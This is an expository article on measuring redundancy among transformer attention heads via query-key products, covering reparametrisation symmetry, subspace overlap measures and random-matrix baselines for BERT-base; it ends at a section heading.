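# Do attention heads share query-key subspaces? Measuring redundancy through the product of projection matrices

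## How attention heads score tokens, and what sharing a subspace means

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Its attention layers let the representation of one token take in information from the others. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head has its own learned matrices for computing how strongly one token should draw on another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design and argued that several heads can attend to information "from different representation subspaces", which the averaging in a single head hinders.

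The architecture allows heads to use different subspaces but does not require it, so two heads with separate matrices may read the same directions of their input after training. If many heads in a layer do this, the layer stores much the same projections several times, and a smaller shared set might replace them. Testing for this requires defining precisely what a head computes and what "reading the same directions" means.

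### From tokens to attention weights

BERT-base is a convenient example. It is the smaller of the two main models that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained to fill in masked words in *BERT*. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each and represents every token as a vector of 768 numbers. The first layer receives the sum of three learned vectors for each token, which represent the token itself, its sentence and its position. Each later layer receives the previous layer's output vectors.

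Take two tokens with vectors x and y, written as columns. To compute how much the first token should draw on the second, a head turns x into a query with its query matrix W_Q, and y into a key with its key matrix W_K:

q = W_Q^T x,  k = W_K^T y

In BERT-base both matrices have 768 rows and 64 columns, so the query and the key are lists of 64 numbers. This 64 is the head dimension, d_k. The head multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results (the dot product) and divides by the square root of d_k, here 8:

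score(x, y) = q · k / √d_k

Vaswani and colleagues chose the divisor because they suspected that scores much larger than 1 would leave the next step, the softmax, with gradients too small to learn from. If the entries of queries and keys were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d_k. With 64 entries, its typical size would be 8.

The softmax turns one token's scores against all the others into weights that add up to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The full table of weights for a text is the head's attention pattern. A third matrix, W_V, turns every token into a value, and the head's output for a token is the average of the values under that token's weights. For a whole sequence at once, with queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the formula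 is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QK^T / √d_k) V

The layer then joins the outputs of its 12 heads and mixes them with one more matrix. A head's values don't affect its own scores. In a 2021 paper on the research site Transformer Circuits Thread, Elhage and colleagues stressed that which tokens a head moves information from is separate from what information it moves. Query-key subspaces concern only which tokens the head draws from.

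### The score as a single matrix

Substituting the definitions of q and k into the dot product gives

q · k = (W_Q^T x)^T (W_K^T y) = x^T W_Q W_K^T y

The score can now be written without separate queries and keys, using only the two token vectors, x and y, and one matrix, W_Q W_K^T, the head's query-key product. This score is a bilinear form, meaning that it is linear in x when y is fixed and linear in y when x is fixed. Models aren't run this way because multiplying the matrices out wastes a great deal of computation, but the product is the natural unit for analysis. Recent work still uses it, including *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) and *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026).

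A small example shows what the product contains. Suppose each token is a vector of three numbers and the head dimension is 1, with W_Q = (1, 0, 0) and W_K = (0, 2, 0). For a query token x and a key token y, the dot product is 2 · x₁ · y₂, so the head uses only the first coordinate of x and the second coordinate of y.

The sizes in BERT-base are as follows, with the number i to tell heads apart.

| Object | Symbol | Size |
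| --- | --- | --- |
| Token vector | x or y | 768 |
| Query or key matrix of head i | W_Q(i) or W_K(i) | 768 × 64 |
| Query or key | q or k | 64 |
| Query-key product of head i | W_Q(i) W_K(i)^T | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 |
| All 12 query (or key) matrices side by side | [W_Q(1), …, W_Q(12)] | 768 × 768 |

The product is a large matrix, but its rank, the number of independent directions it keeps, cannot exceed 64 because x is reduced to 64 numbers along the way. On the query side, the other 704 dimensions of the input have no effect on the head's scores, and the same is true of another 704 on the key side. *Traveling Words* (2023) notes that a token whose vector lies entirely in the unused query dimensions scores zero against every key, and therefore attends to all tokens equally.

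Two complications come with real models. BERT adds a learned bias to each query and each key, b_Q and b_K. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, expanded the dot product with these in place:

x^T W_Q W_K^T y + b_Q^T W_K^T y + x^T W_Q b_K + b_Q^T b_K

The last two terms do not depend on y, so they shift all of one token's scores by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the shift. The second term does not cancel. It favors certain keys regardless of the query, and a measurement of the query-key product alone misses this effect.

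The other complication is how the model encodes position. BERT adds position vectors to the tokens at the input, so a head uses the same bilinear form at every distance between tokens. Rotary encoding gives the head a different bilinear form for each distance (O'Desky, 2026, *On attention heads and bilinear forms*).

### Counting the directions a matrix uses

The column space of a matrix is the set of all weighted sums of its columns. The columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span the plane of vectors whose third number is zero, and so do (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), so different matrices can have the same column space. A head's query subspace is the column space of its query matrix, because a token vector perpendicular to all 64 columns produces a query of zeros. Its key subspace is the column space of its key matrix. As long as each matrix has 64 independent columns, the columns of the product W_Q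 W_K^T span the query subspace and its rows span the key subspace.

The rank of a matrix is the dimension of its column space. A matrix with columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) has rank 2, and one with columns (1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0) has rank 1. Changing the last column slightly, to (2, 0.001, 0), raises the rank to 2. Trained weights contain many such small deviations, so the plain rank of a trained matrix is nearly always the maximum its shape allows.

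Multiplying every vector of length 1 by a matrix produces an ellipse or its higher-dimensional counterpart. The matrix's singular values are the lengths of the half-axes, listed from longest to shortest. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has singular values 3 and 1. The number of nonzero singular values is the matrix's rank, and their sizes measure how much each direction matters.

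Captured energy is the sum of the squares of the largest few singular values, as a share of the sum of the squares of all of them. If the singular values are 3, 2 and 1, their squares are 9, 4 and 1, so the first direction captures 9/14, or 64%, and the first two together capture 93%. The share always needs to be reported with the number of directions it covers. Because squaring gives large values more weight, a long tail of small ones can have little effect on the share while still affecting some scores.

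Effective rank avoids choosing a cut-off. Roy and Vetterli's *The Effective Rank* (2007) defines it as exp(H), where H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ is the entropy of the shares pₖ, and each share is a singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of exactly 2. The values 3 and 1 give shares of 0.75 and 0.25 and an effective rank of about 1.75. The result always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and rotating the coordinates does not change it. The paper's example is a 4 × 4 correlation matrix with a parameter ρ. Its rank is 4 for any ρ strictly between −1 and 1, but by the paper's formula its effective rank falls from 4 at ρ = 0 to about 3.1 at ρ = 0.5 and about 1.5 at ρ = 0.9. Effective ranks from different studies are comparable only under the same normalisation, because taking the shares from the squared singular values instead gives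 1.38 for the pair 3 and 1.

These numbers mean little without a random baseline, the value that the same measure takes for independent random heads of the same shape. For example, O'Desky found that in all 9,512 heads of fourteen language models, the symmetric part of the bilinear form (its average with its own transpose) had exactly twice as many nonzero eigenvalues as the head dimension, and exactly half of them were negative. O'Desky also proved that almost any query and key matrices of those shapes give the same count, so the pattern is not evidence of anything learned in training. Subspace overlap also has a nonzero baseline. A random 64-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space contains, on average, one twelfth of the squared length of any given vector, so even unrelated heads of that size overlap by about 8%.

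### Four senses of redundancy

"Redundant heads" can mean at least four things. A head may be removable without hurting the model's performance. Two heads may produce similar attention patterns on the texts tested. Two heads may read the same subspaces on the query side, the key side or both. Or two heads may have the same query-key product, in which case, biases aside, they give the same score to every possible pair of tokens.

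Early research tested whether heads can be removed and whether their attention patterns are similar. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) removed about 40% of the heads from a BERT model and 20% from a translation model before performance dropped noticeably. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) pruned 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian translation model, with further training, and lost 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard score of translation quality. More recently, *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury, 2026) switched off 729 heads of GPT-2-XL, which slightly improved its predictions on the text used to choose those heads. *On Attention Redundancy* (Bian, Huang and colleagues, 2021) compared the attention patterns of all 144 heads in BERT-base under seven distance functions and found that the most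 similar patterns were in the same or neighbouring layers.

Testing whether a model can do without a head does not establish whether heads share subspaces, because a head can be useless without duplicating another. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes heads that place surplus attention on the marker at the start of the text. A model may work without such a head even if no other head reads the same directions. Two heads may also read the same subspaces and both be necessary, since they can weight the shared directions differently or move different values. Removal results also depend on which other heads remain. In the translation model of Michel and colleagues, only 8 of 96 encoder heads made a statistically significant difference when removed singly, and half of those removals improved the score. Yet performance fell sharply once they pruned more than a fifth of the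 model's heads together. They describe the heads that could be removed singly as "redundant given the rest of the model", which is a narrower claim than duplication.

Similar attention patterns are a better sign that two heads share a subspace, but still an unreliable one. Suppose one head computes x₁y₁ and another computes x₂y₂. If the first two coordinates are equal in every token of the test data, the heads produce identical patterns while reading perpendicular directions. If the second head instead computes −x₁y₁, it reads the same direction as the first but attends to the opposite tokens. Something like the first case, where patterns match but directions differ, may well occur in BERT. Bian and colleagues found very similar clusters of heads when they fed the model random tokens. They suspected the special markers that BERT's input format puts at the start and after each sentence, which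 attract much of the attention in some heads. Two heads can attend to the same marker for quite different reasons.

The pair x₁y₁ and −x₁y₁ also shows how the last two senses differ. Equal products imply equal subspaces, but heads with equal subspaces can still have different products, even opposite ones. The heads in a layer could therefore share subspaces strongly even if no two of them do the same thing. Measuring either kind of sharing has to start from the products, because a head's query and key matrices can both change while its scores stay the same.

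Cordonnier and colleagues moved from removing heads to asking whether they learn "overlapping or distinct concepts", and used BERT-base as their test case. Its dimensions allow either answer. Each layer has twelve heads of 64 dimensions, which add up to 768, the width of the input, so the heads have just enough room to read twelve entirely separate query subspaces and twelve entirely separate key subspaces. They could also all share one 64-dimensional query subspace and one 64-dimensional key subspace. The question is where trained layers fall between these extremes, and how far that is from where independent random heads would fall.

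## Why comparing query or key matrices one at a time misleads

Comparing two heads' query matrices, and then their key matrices, is an unreliable way to look for shared subspaces, because a head's attention scores do not determine its query and key matrices. Two heads can give the same score to every pair of tokens and still have matrices with nothing visibly in common.

### Many pairs of matrices give the same scores

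Take any invertible 64 × 64 matrix A. Replace a head's query matrix W_Q by W_Q A, and its key matrix W_K by W_K A^(-T), where A^(-T) is the transpose of A's inverse. The new product is

(W_Q A)(W_K A^(-T))^T = W_Q A A^(-1) W_K^T = W_Q W_K^T

so every score stays the same. For individual tokens, the query q becomes A^T q and the key k becomes A^(-1) k, and the two changes cancel in the dot product. Biases cause no trouble as long as they change in the same way as the queries and keys they belong to.

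This is the head's reparametrisation freedom, also called a gauge symmetry. If A is a rotation R, its inverse transpose is R itself, so queries and keys rotate together and their dot products don't change. If A scales every dimension by a number c, it multiplies the queries by c and divides the keys by c. A general A can also stretch some of the 64 dimensions while shrinking others.

A has 64² = 4,096 entries, and almost any choice of them gives an invertible matrix, so each head in BERT-base has 4,096 dimensions of freedom. Its query and key matrices have 98,304 entries in total, which leaves 94,208 dimensions for their product. Across 144 heads, the freedom adds up to 589,824 dimensions. The value and output matrices have the same kind and amount of freedom, which brings the total to 1,179,648. *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (Wang and Wang,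 2026) similarly reports over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million parameters. About 1% of the parameters are redundant in this sense, but not because heads duplicate each other, since a single head has the same freedom.

No other change to the query and key matrices keeps their product the same. Suppose two heads have equal products and each of their matrices has 64 independent columns. The columns of the product span the query subspace, so the heads have the same query subspace, and the second head's query matrix must be W_Q A for some invertible A. The products are then equal only if the second head's key matrix is W_K A^(-T). *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) applies this fact to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix. The heads in a group must also share one A, so two of them have equal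 products only if their query matrices are identical.

Wang and Wang proved that only three kinds of change preserve the function of a whole standard attention layer: the changes above, their counterparts for values and outputs, and reordering the heads. The proof assumes that the projection matrices have full column rank and places a further condition on how freely the inputs can vary each head's attention. In GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, these changes preserved the outputs to machine precision, while other changes caused large errors. Rotary encoding leaves much less freedom to change the queries and keys, typically d_k dimensions per head instead of d_k².

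*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar theorem, assuming that no two heads in a layer have the same product. This assumption rules out the most extreme form of redundancy. Two heads with equal products have identical attention patterns, so the layer's output depends only on the sum of what they do with the values, and either head could take over the other's part. When all the products differ, no head's contribution can be rebuilt exactly from the others, so Tran and colleagues say that each head "plays its own unique role". But this holds even when the products differ only slightly and the heads have the same subspaces.

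Training gives heads no reason to choose matching matrices either. SS (2026), in *Your Query Is My Key*, derived an identity for the gradients of the training loss, G_Q for the query matrix and G_K for the key matrix:

W_Q^T G_Q = G_K^T W_K

Multiplying a head's query matrix W_Q by any invertible matrix A, and its key matrix W_K by the inverse transpose of A, leaves the product W_Q W_Kᵀ unchanged. In a model without rotary encoding, this change also leaves the loss unchanged, whatever the loss function and data, so the loss has zero slope along every change that A can make. If two heads learn the same product, how each one splits it into queries and keys therefore depends on its random starting weights and the details of the optimiser.

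### Three heads in four dimensions

Suppose tokens are vectors of four numbers and the head dimension is 2. Write e1 to e4 for the unit vectors along the four coordinates, and consider three heads:

- Head A has W_Q = [e1, e2] and W_K = [e3, e4].
- Head B has W_Q = [e2, −e1] and W_K = [e4, −e3].
- Head C has W_Q = [e1, e2] and W_K = [e4, e3].

For a query token x and a key token y, head A computes the score x₁y₃ + x₂y₄. Head B computes x₂y₄ + (−x₁)(−y₃), which equals head A's score because head B's query and key matrices are head A's, both rotated by a quarter turn. Head C computes x₁y₄ + x₂y₃. If x is e1, heads A and B give the key token e3 a score of 1 and the key token e4 a score of 0, and head C does the reverse.

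The cosine similarity of two matrices is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the matrices' lengths as flattened vectors. It is 1 for identical matrices and 0 for orthogonal ones.

| Pair | Cosine of query matrices | Cosine of key matrices | Query and key subspaces | Cosine of products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | Same | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 | Same | 0 |

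Judged by their query matrices alone, A and B look unrelated although the two heads are interchangeable, and A and C look identical although their products have nothing in common. Comparing subspaces works better, since all three heads read the same plane on the query side and the same plane on the key side. But A and C connect the directions of those planes differently, and only comparing the products shows this.

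The problem is just as bad at BERT's size. Suppose a head is copied with the same random rotation applied to its queries and keys. If the head's 64 query columns are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity between the original and copied query matrices is the sum of the rotation's diagonal entries divided by 64. This averages 0, with a typical size of 1/64, or about 0.016. For two independent random query matrices, the typical size is about 0.005. A perfect duplicate would therefore be very hard to pick out by cosine similarity.

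### What rotations hide, and what they don't

Cordonnier and colleagues recognised that comparing query or key matrices directly is not enough, and they turned to the products for this reason. Their explanation contains a slip, though, which is in both versions of the paper. They describe two heads whose query and key matrices differ by a common rotation R, and write that these heads "can have orthogonal column-spaces" and that the two query matrices side by side can have full rank. Neither is possible. Every column of W_Q R is a weighted sum of the columns of W_Q, and since R is invertible the reverse holds too, so the two column spaces are the same. Side by side, the matrices are

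[W_Q, W_Q R] = W_Q [I, R]

where I is the identity matrix. The rank of this is the rank of W_Q alone. With BERT's dimensions it is 64 and never 128. The argument works for any invertible A, and heads A and B are a small case of it: their query columns are e1, e2, e2 and −e1, which span a plane.

Studying products was still the right decision, but the mistaken claim that rotations can make column spaces orthogonal affects which other measurements one can trust. If it were true, comparing subspaces would be as useless as comparing entries. Rotations affect only comparisons of entries and of individual columns. They don't even change the singular values of a layer's concatenated query matrices, because rotating each head's block is the same as multiplying the concatenation by one larger matrix that preserves lengths.

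Scaling, which Cordonnier and colleagues also mentioned, makes the spectrum (the list of singular values) of the concatenated queries unreliable. For example, a new head D with W_Q = [e3, e4] and W_K = [e1, e2] has a query subspace perpendicular to head A's. The concatenated query matrices of A and D have singular values 1, 1, 1 and 1. The first two capture 50% of the energy, and the effective rank is 4, as it should be for two heads with nothing in common on the query side. If we multiply head D's queries by 10 and divide its keys by 10, no attention score changes, but the singular values become 10, 10, 1 and 1. Two directions now capture 99% of the energy, and the effective rank drops to about 2.7. The concatenated keys also go from 50% to 99%. Someone looking only at these spectra would conclude that the layer is strongly low-rank, although only the scale of one head's queries and keys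 has changed.

The spectrum of a single head's query matrix has a related weakness. Multiplying the whole matrix by 10 or rotating it doesn't change its captured energy or effective rank, but stretching it unevenly does. A head with W_Q = [e1, e2] and W_K = [e3, 0.1 e4] has the same product as one with W_Q = [e1, 0.1 e2] and W_K = [e3, e4], but the effective rank of the query matrix is 2 in the first head and about 1.36 in the second. Whether a head's queries look low-rank can therefore depend on whether the factor of 0.1 is in the query matrix or the key matrix.

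### How far apart queries and keys are in trained models

A factor of 10 is much larger than is usual in trained models. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, examined eight public models and computed the factor c that makes paired projection matrices equal in overall size when one is multiplied by c and the other is divided by c. The values of c ranged from 0.837 to 1.077, so one matrix was between about 0.70 and 1.16 times the size of its partner.

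Weight decay, a common training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, is probably part of the reason. Among all pairs of matrices with the same product, those with the smallest total sum of squares have query and key matrices of equal size, so weight decay tends to even out differences in scale. It does not constrain rotations, because they leave the sum of squares unchanged. Even with complete balance, each head in BERT-base would have 2,016 dimensions of rotation, so comparing entries would still mislead. Equal overall size also does not guarantee balance in each of the 64 dimensions.

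Small imbalances could still matter for some measures. Kim rescaled heads, checked that the models' predictions stayed the same, and then ranked the heads by gradient size, a common shortcut for judging their importance. In 66 tests on text classifiers, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after rescaling was one in three. In the worst case, Kim removed 22 heads from a sentiment classifier according to each ranking. The two selections differed in four heads, and the resulting models reached 50.92% and 94.84% accuracy. Ranking heads by the effect of switching them off gave the same top three before and after rescaling in all 66 tests. The removal experiments of Michel, Levy and Neubig avoid this problem because they scored each head by the gradient with respect to a switch on its output, and that gradient does not depend on how the head's product is split between its two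 matrices.

### Lining heads up before comparing them

One way around the freedom is to find the A that makes two heads' matrices agree best, then compare the aligned matrices. For example, *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them* (2024) reports the cosine similarity between the keys of different heads in LLaMA2-7B before and after rotating the heads into alignment. The rotation raised the similarity significantly, so the raw comparison had understated how alike the keys were.

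However, this rise in similarity has to be compared with a random baseline. The best-fitting rotation can never lower the similarity it optimises, because leaving the heads as they are is one of the options, and it will also raise the similarity of unrelated heads. Aligning the keys alone can also mislead. Swapping the two key columns of head C makes its key matrix identical to head A's, but the same swap then has to apply to head C's queries, which no longer match head A's. A fair alignment must fit queries and keys with a single matrix A.

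Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, fitted both at once, though to compare separately trained models instead of heads within a layer. They replaced the first attention layer of small image and text models with fresh random weights, trained it several times, and measured the loss barrier between pairs of results, which is the extra loss from blending two models' weights in varying proportions. They first matched the heads by their query-key and value-output products, because these do not depend on the freedom. Of the 24 possible orders of four heads, the chosen one ranked between 2.2 and 4.7 on average, depending on the dataset and the position encoding.

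Putting the heads in the right order alone left 62–91% of the loss barrier that plain blending produced. Rotating the matched heads' internal coordinates into alignment cut this to 10–16%, and a further optimisation step brought it to 7–12%. Most of the apparent disagreement between matched heads therefore came from the coordinates in which each head stored its queries, keys and values. We can't tell from this experiment how much came from the queries and keys and how much from the values, because the method aligned both.

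Alignment is also slow with many heads because each pair of heads needs its own fit. It is quicker to compute a standard pair of matrices for each head from the singular value decomposition of the product, U Σ V^T, where Σ holds the singular values and the columns of U and V are the matching query and key directions. Setting W_Q = U Σ^(1/2) and W_K = V Σ^(1/2) gives a balanced pair that is unique up to signs if the nonzero singular values are all different. But when two of them are nearly equal, a tiny change in the product can rotate the corresponding columns a long way, so comparing these standard matrices column by column is still risky.

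### Which comparisons are valid

The safest course is to compare quantities that the freedom cannot change. For a query subspace, one such quantity is the projection matrix

Π = W_Q (W_Q^T W_Q)^(-1) W_Q^T

which keeps the part of a token vector inside the query subspace and removes the rest. Replacing W_Q by W_Q A gives the same Π. The overlap of two heads is the sum of the diagonal entries of Π(1)Π(2), divided by 64. It is 1 for identical subspaces, 0 for perpendicular ones and about one twelfth for random ones of BERT's size; principal angles give the same information direction by direction.

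The table shows whether common comparisons give the same result after each head undergoes a rotation, a rescaling by a positive factor, or a general invertible change A.

| Comparison | Rotation | Rescaling | Any A | What a valid comparison discards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine similarity of all entries | No | Yes | No | |
| Cosine similarity of individual columns | No | Yes | No | |
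| Captured energy or effective rank of one head's query matrix | Yes | Yes | No | |
| Captured energy or effective rank of concatenated query matrices | Yes | No | No | |
| Exact rank of concatenated query matrices | Yes | Yes | Yes | How much each direction matters |
| Query subspace or key subspace | Yes | Yes | Yes | The strength of each direction, and which query direction goes with which key direction |
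| Query-key product of each head | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only how the head splits the product into queries and keys |
| Summed product of a layer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Which head contributed what |

The same answers apply to key matrices. The exact rank is valid but has little practical use, because tiny deviations count as much as large ones. Comparing subspaces has a milder form of this problem, because a direction that barely affects any score counts as much as the head's strongest one. Two heads that match in every important respect can therefore still have only a modest overlap.

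Comparing heads by their products loses the least information, but it can be too strict. Adding the same amount to all of one token's scores doesn't change the softmax's output, so two heads with different products may still attend in the same way. To allow for this, Tran and colleagues subtracted each row's average from that row of the product before comparing heads. The part this removes has no effect on attention if the entries of every key token's vector add up to the same total. BERT's token vectors generally don't have this property, because its normalisation step multiplies each coordinate by a separate learned factor, which makes the totals differ between tokens. Tran and colleagues also attached each bias to its query or key matrix as an extra row. The enlarged product includes the preference for certain keys that the plain product leaves out, and the same choices of A leave it unchanged.

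## BERT: the spectrum of the concatenated query-key product

Cordonnier and colleagues started this line of work by measuring all twelve layers of pretrained BERT-base. In each layer, they computed the captured energy for each head alone and for all twelve heads together. Each head's energy was spread over many of its 64 directions. With the heads combined, one third of the 768 directions held "almost all the energy". They concluded that heads learn to focus on the same subspaces, and they based a new kind of attention layer on that conclusion.

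Independent random heads produce much the same contrast between the two curves, and heads with no direction in common can too, so the contrast is not strong evidence that heads share subspaces.

### What the 2020 figure shows

Cordonnier and colleagues took a single head's query-key product, W_Q(i) W_K(i)^T, and found its principal components, the directions that hold the most energy. They plotted the cumulative share of the energy from the first component up to all 64. The same panel has separate curves for the head's query and key matrices.

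For a whole layer, they placed the twelve query matrices side by side to form one 768 × 768 matrix W_Q, and formed W_K from the key matrices in the same way. They then plotted the curves for W_Q, W_K and the product W_Q W_K^T, this time up to 768 components. Bold lines mark the averages. They write that the matrices' "concatenation is indeed low rank", but the caption makes clear that this refers to the product of the concatenated matrices.

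"Low rank" here means that a few hundred directions capture most of the product's energy. The term can't be meant literally, because the product of two trained square matrices nearly always has full rank. The text gives no percentage, only "almost all", which makes the result hard to compare with a baseline.

It also matters whether the curves use squared singular values. In the figure from Cordonnier and colleagues, the vertical axis is labeled "captured variance" and the horizontal axis "PCA components". In principal component analysis (PCA), the variance along a component is proportional to the square of a singular value, so the curves almost certainly show captured energy as defined earlier. The public code, *collaborative attention*, doesn't confirm this, because it includes instructions for converting trained layers and training new ones but none for drawing this figure.

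Standard PCA also subtracts each column's average first, and the paper does not mention whether this step was done. It would change the overall shape little, because subtracting the averages can lower the rank by at most one, and each new singular value lies between the old one in the same position and the next one down. The change could be visible only if the first component were very large.

### The concatenated product is a sum

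Multiplying the concatenated matrices pairs each head's query block with the same head's key block:

W_Q W_K^T = [W_Q(1), …, W_Q(12)] [W_K(1), …, W_K(12)]^T = W_Q(1) W_K(1)^T + … + W_Q(12) W_K(12)^T

The concatenated product is the sum of the twelve heads' query-key products, because no term combines one head's queries with another head's keys. For a pair of tokens, it gives the total of the heads' scores. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) states the same identity.

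BERT never sums scores across heads. Each head applies the softmax to its own scores, so a high score in one head can't cancel a low score in another. The summed product describes a layer with the same weights but a single head of dimension 768.

If all twelve heads read the same 64-dimensional query subspace, every column of each head's query-key product lies in that subspace, and so does every column of the sum. The sum then has rank at most 64, so one twelfth of its 768 directions hold all the energy. The same is true if the heads share a key subspace. Energy spread evenly over all 768 directions would therefore rule out all twelve heads sharing either a query or a key subspace completely.

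But sharing on one side is enough to make the sum low-rank. Suppose all twelve heads have the same query matrix but perpendicular key subspaces, so they share nothing on the key side. The sum still has rank at most 64. We therefore can't tell from a steep curve for the summed product whether the heads share subspaces on one side or both.

Cordonnier and colleagues needed the reverse inference, from a steep curve to shared subspaces. This is where the measurement has trouble.

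### Adding can hide directions

Heads A and C from the four-dimensional example read the same two directions on each side but pair them differently. Their summed product is

(e1 e3^T + e2 e4^T) + (e1 e4^T + e2 e3^T) = (e1 + e2)(e3 + e4)^T

This matrix has rank one, and its only nonzero singular value is 2. A single direction on each side captures 100% of its energy, even though the two heads together use two directions on each side. The addition preserves the total energy, since each head's product has energy 2 and the sum has energy 4. But it keeps only the pattern the heads share, which pairs x₁ + x₂ with y₃ + y₄, and loses the difference between them.

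If we replaced the two heads' query and key matrices with the one direction that the sum retains, both heads would compute the same score for every pair of tokens. So even where heads share subspaces, the sum can have fewer directions than the heads need.

Addition can also hide sharing, so the summed product can either overstate or understate it. Suppose one head computes 10x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ and another computes −10x₁y₁ + x₃y₃. Each head has 99% of its energy in the same query direction and the same key direction. The large terms cancel in the sum, leaving x₂y₂ + x₃y₃, which has two equal singular values and no component in the shared directions.

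### Large heads can look like shared heads

A more worrying case is a layer with no sharing, where the query subspaces of its twelve heads are all perpendicular to each other, and so are the key subspaces. Each head's product has 64 equal singular values. Because the subspaces don't overlap, the singular values of the sum are those of the twelve heads put in one list.

If all heads have the same norm (the square root of a product's energy), the list contains 768 equal numbers, and one third of the directions holds exactly one third of the energy. Now make the products of four heads ten times as large as the others. With the energy of a small head set to 1, the four large heads have energy 100 each and the eight small ones have energy 1 each:

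4 × 100 / (4 × 100 + 8 × 1) = 400/408 ≈ 98%

Four heads with 64 directions each give 256 directions, one third of the 768 dimensions. That third therefore holds "almost all the energy", even though no two heads share a direction.

The effect does not require a factor as large as ten. If four heads are larger than the rest by a factor r, the top third holds r²/(r² + 2) of the energy, which is 87% at r ≈ 3.7 and 95% at r ≈ 6.2. Because the product scales with both queries and keys, a head reaches 6.2 if its queries and keys are each about 2.5 times as large as those of the other heads. Smaller differences between heads are enough if the singular values within each head are also uneven, which they always are in practice.

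Cordonnier and colleagues did not report the norms of BERT's heads, so we can't tell how much of their curve this explains. There is some reason to expect differences between heads in trained models. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) mapped the unusually large individual weights in several models. They found that these weights formed bands of rows in the query matrices, and they linked the bands to particular heads.

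Differences in head size are real. A large head's scores vary more, so its attention is usually sharper, and it may be more important to the model. But size is a property of a single head, and the question here is what different heads have in common.

### What independent random heads would give

The most basic control is an untrained layer, where W_Q and W_K contain independent random numbers. The share of their product's energy in the top third of the directions can be calculated without simulation, because the singular values of large random matrices follow known limiting laws. The captured-energy figures below are a new calculation from those laws.

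For one large square matrix, the law is that of Marchenko and Pastur. If we scale the squared singular values x so that their average is 1, their density is

P(x) = √((4 − x)/x) / (2π), for x between 0 and 4

To find the share of directions above some value of x, we integrate this density from x up to 4. To find their share of the energy, we integrate x times the density over the same range. Substituting x = 2 + 2 cos u, with u between 0 and π, gives both in closed form:

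share of directions = (u − sin u)/π

share of energy = (2u − sin 2u)/(2π)

At u ≈ 1.969, the share of directions is one third and the share of energy is 0.741, so the top third of a random square matrix's directions holds about 74% of its energy.

The product of two such matrices follows a different law. Penson and Życzkowski (2011), in *Product of Ginibre matrices*, derived explicit formulas for products of any number of large square Gaussian matrices. The squared singular values follow a Fuss–Catalan distribution whose order is the number of matrices multiplied. For two matrices, x ranges from 0 to 27/4, compared with 0 to 4 for one matrix.

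Forrester and Liu (2014), in *Raney distributions and random matrix theory*, review a form of the density that is easier to integrate. It writes x in terms of an angle φ between 0 and π/3. For two matrices their expression simplifies to

x = (4 cos²φ − 1)³ / (4 cos²φ)

Integrating as before gives

share of directions = (3φ + tan φ − 2 sin 2φ)/π

share of energy = (3φ − sin 2φ + ½ sin 4φ − ⅔ sin 6φ + tan φ − (tan³φ)/12)/π

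Both shares are 0 at φ = 0 and 1 at φ = π/3, as they should be. The share of directions reaches one third at φ ≈ 0.718, where the share of energy is 0.869. **A third of the directions therefore holds about 87% of the energy of a product of two random matrices, without any training.**

The same formulas give the rest of the random curves, at sizes that match BERT-base:

| Directions kept, out of 768 | Energy of one random square matrix | Energy of the product of two |
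| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 27% | 39% |
| 128 | 47% | 62% |
| 256 | 74% | 87% |
| 384 | 89% | 96% |
| 512 | 97% | 99% |

These are limits for infinitely large matrices, but the error at 768 dimensions should be far too small to affect the comparison. Under mild conditions, the same limits hold for non-Gaussian entries that are independent with mean 0 and equal variance.

A single random head is the product of a 768 × 64 query matrix and the transpose of a 768 × 64 key matrix. Under the corresponding limiting law, the top third of its 64 directions holds only 49.6% of the energy. With random heads, the top third's share thus rises from about half for a single head to 87% for the whole layer. Cordonnier and colleagues saw a similar contrast in BERT and took it as a sign that the heads share subspaces.

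### Why the random curves differ

The difference comes from the shapes of the matrices. A 768 × 64 random matrix has far fewer columns than dimensions, so the columns are nearly perpendicular to each other and the singular values are fairly similar. A 768 × 768 random matrix has as many columns as dimensions. Some combinations of its columns are long and others nearly cancel out, so the singular values spread from nearly zero to about twice their typical size. Multiplying two such matrices widens the spread further.

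The variance of the squared singular values quantifies this. For the product of two random 768 × d matrices, scaled so that these values average 1, the variance in the limit is 2d/768. For a head (d = 64) this is 1/6. For the layer (d = 768) it is 2, which agrees with the second moment of 3 that Penson and Życzkowski list for the product of two square matrices. The variance is twelve times as large for the layer only because the layer has twelve times as many columns.

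Random heads overlap by one twelfth on average. This is small for one pair, but each head overlaps with eleven others, and the small overlaps add up. If heads had perfectly separate subspaces, equal norms and the same spectrum, the single-head and whole-layer curves would be identical, because the layer would repeat every singular value twelve times. A whole-layer curve steeper than the single-head curve is therefore evidence that the heads depart from this arrangement, but random heads depart from it too.

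### How BERT compares with 87%

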